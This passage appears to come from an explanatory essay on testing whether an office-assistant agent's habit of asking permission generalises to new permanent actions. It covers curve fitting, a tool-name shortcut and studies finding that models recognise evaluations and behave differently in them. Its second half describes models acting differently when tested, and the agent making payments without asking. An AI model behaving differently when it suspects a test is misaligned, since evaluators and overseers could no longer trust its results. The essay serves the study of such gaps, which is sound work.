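| 1 | 90% | 89% | 89% | 94% |
| 2 | 82% | 82% | 83% | 87% |
| 3 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 4 | 24% | 70% | 69% | 63% |

The exponential and the straight line both fit distances 1 and 2 almost perfectly, so probes at those distances cannot distinguish them, and both fit badly at distance 4. The Gaussian fits slightly better at distance 4 and worse elsewhere. A stretched exponential with an exponent of about 6 can match the rates at distances 0, 3 and 4, but it predicts 94% at distance 2, where the agent asks only 82% of the time. A tester who stopped at distance 3 could not have predicted the rate at distance 4 by choosing a different smooth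 curve.

The exponential law could still hold if, in the agent's own space, paying a supplier lies nearly 18 units from the training stimulus instead of 4. It may lie that far away, but the tester could find out only by measuring how the agent responds to payments, and the law was supposed to make that measurement unnecessary.

The error would be expensive. In 1,000 payments like those in the test, the trusting tester would expect the agent to make about 300 without permission, but at the observed rate it would make about 760.

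The tester repeats the test on an agent trained with another random seed and plots its results separately, because an average can have a shape that no single agent's results have. The tester also makes a separate plot for the copy trained on payments, which asks before payments in 47 of 50 runs and before deleting shared files in 40. Caution therefore generalises from payments to files in 80% of runs, but from files to payments in only 24%. This difference would be lost in Shepard's formula, which combines the two rates into a single g of 0.46.

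### Finding out why the agent stops asking

The curve shows where the drop occurs but not why. In every training example, the action was permanent and the tool's name contained the word "delete". The agent may have learned to ask before permanent actions, or before using any tool with "delete" in its name. The probes at distances 1 to 3 also have both properties, while payments are permanent but use a tool called "pay". The reversible twins can't distinguish the two explanations because they have neither property, since their actions can be undone and their tools have names such as "move to bin".

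Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind described this problem in a simpler setting in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021). They trained two agents to find a reward in one arm of a T-shaped maze. One agent saw only mazes where the reward was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. The other saw all four combinations of floor and reward location. In mazes like the first agent's, both chose the correct arm about 99% of the time.

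The researchers then moved the reward at random without changing the floor. The agent with the varied training still chose correctly more than 99% of the time, but the other agent did so only about half the time, because it had been following the floor. Watching the agents in ordinary mazes could not have revealed this. However, the method requires the tester to suspect the right feature, and Déletang and colleagues concede that identifying it can be much harder than discovering that something is wrong.

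The tester suspects that the tool's name affects the office assistant's behaviour. Pochampally's benchmark includes scenarios that cross risky wording with risky consequences, and the same design works here. The agent again has to remove shared files, but the tool is called either "delete" or "clear", and its description states either that the removal is permanent or that anyone can restore the files for 30 days.

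| | Tool called "delete" | Tool called "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Asks in 47 of 50 runs | Asks in 15 of 50 runs |
| Restorable | Asks in 44 of 50 runs | Asks in 3 of 50 runs |

Changing the tool's name from "delete" to "clear" lowers the rate of asking by 64 points when the removal is permanent and by 82 points when it is restorable. Making the removal restorable lowers the rate by only 6 points when the tool is called "delete" and 24 when it is called "clear". The agent has mainly learned to ask before using a tool called "delete". This may also explain why caution spread better from payments to files than from files to payments, since the copy trained on payments had no such word to rely on.

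A tester who trusted the fitted curve would also be wrong about nearer actions. People might place "clearing the project archive" at distance 2, where the curve puts the rate of asking at 82%, but the agent could ask much less often because of the tool's name. The developer should retrain the agent with varied names and then test it with names not used in training.

The tester cannot foresee every such shortcut, but can routinely vary details that shouldn't matter, such as file names, the order of the tools or the politeness of the request. Melanie Mitchell recommends this in the review *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* (2026), where she argues that researchers should examine not just a system's accuracy but also how it handles variations of a task and how it solves the task.

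In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell gives the example of letter-string puzzles, such as how "pqrs" should change if "abc" changes to "abd". Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote such puzzles with a reordered alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People solved the new versions about as well as the originals, but the GPT models of the time did substantially worse.

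Another way to learn how a system solves a task is to ask it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Mitchell's group had people and models solve coloured-grid puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. Among correct answers, about 27% of the rules from o3 and Gemini were wrong or were not what the puzzle's designer intended, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The models received the grids as text while people saw pictures, which may account for part of the gap. A stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the answer, so if the office assistant said that it asks because deletion is permanent, the comparison of tool names would be better evidence of why it asks than its explanation.

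### Reducing the curve to one number

The single score that developers often want depends on the mix of runs. Over all 250 runs on permanent actions, the agent asks in 184, or 74%. Excluding the payment runs would raise the score to 86%. Adding another 1,000 runs on shared files to all 250, with the agent asking at the same rate as before on those files, would give 92%, although the agent would be no more cautious.

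*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with an agent that reaches a reward in half of 100 navigation trials. If the tester adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it succeeds in all of them, its score rises to 95% even though it is no better at navigating.

Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with rewards anywhere in a square room and another with rewards only in the southern quarter. When the rewards were in the south, the first agent succeeded 99% of the time and the second 97%. When the researchers moved the reward, the second agent's success fell to 71% in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. Its score would therefore be 97% on a test confined to the south and 61% on an equal mix of all four quarters. The researchers note that performance declined with distance from the south, but distance alone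 cannot explain the 20-point gap between west and east, which are equally far from the south.

Burnell and colleagues recommend grouping trials by the features that should affect difficulty, calculating the success rate in each group and averaging those rates. They applied this to 68 agents on 99 simple tasks from the Animal-AI competition. Two agents had similar overall success rates, but one did well whenever the reward was large and close, while the other's failures were largely unpredictable. A developer could use the predictable agent within its limits, but could not have identified it from the overall rates.

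Averaging by group stops extra runs at one distance from inflating the score, but the score still depends on which distances the test includes. The office assistant's five rates still average 74% with payments and 86% without them, so the developer needs to see the whole curve.

### If the agent recognises the test

All of this assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would at work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. All six behaved worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10 to 37 percentage points.

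Models' success seems to have depended on whether they guessed the purpose of the test, which was to see whether they respected warnings. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 61% of the attempts where they guessed correctly, but in only 23% of those where they thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. Models might guess correctly more often in easier cases, but Hsu and Arnesen also experimented with what models were told. Telling them that they were being tested made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their success substantially in opposite directions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, so the size of the gaps is less certain than their direction.

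Recognising the test could distort the office assistant's curve in either direction. Suppose its true rate of asking before payments is 24%, but in 60% of the payment runs it realises that somebody is testing its caution, and then asks 95% of the time. The measured rate would be 67%, close to the 70% that the exponential predicts, and the tester would wrongly take this as support for the law.

Or suppose that the agent's true rate of asking is 70%, but in 70% of the payment runs it decides that the test is about finishing work without bothering the user. In those runs it asks only 4% of the time. The measured rate would then be 24%, as in the table, and the test itself would have caused the drop. The experiment with tool names makes this less likely, because it found a similar loss of caution with ordinary shared files, but it doesn't rule it out.

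The danger is greatest when some probes look more artificial than others, for example if an invented supplier's invoice is suspiciously tidy. The tester can check for this with a method like that of *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. All 12 did well above chance. If the office assistant identifies the payment scenarios as tests much more often than the deletion scenarios, the tester should rewrite the payment scenarios and run them again.

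If the agent identifies all five kinds equally often, recognition may still raise or lower the whole curve. The tester can then take payment requests from the agent's real work, replay them with the original invoices, and block each payment just before any money moves.
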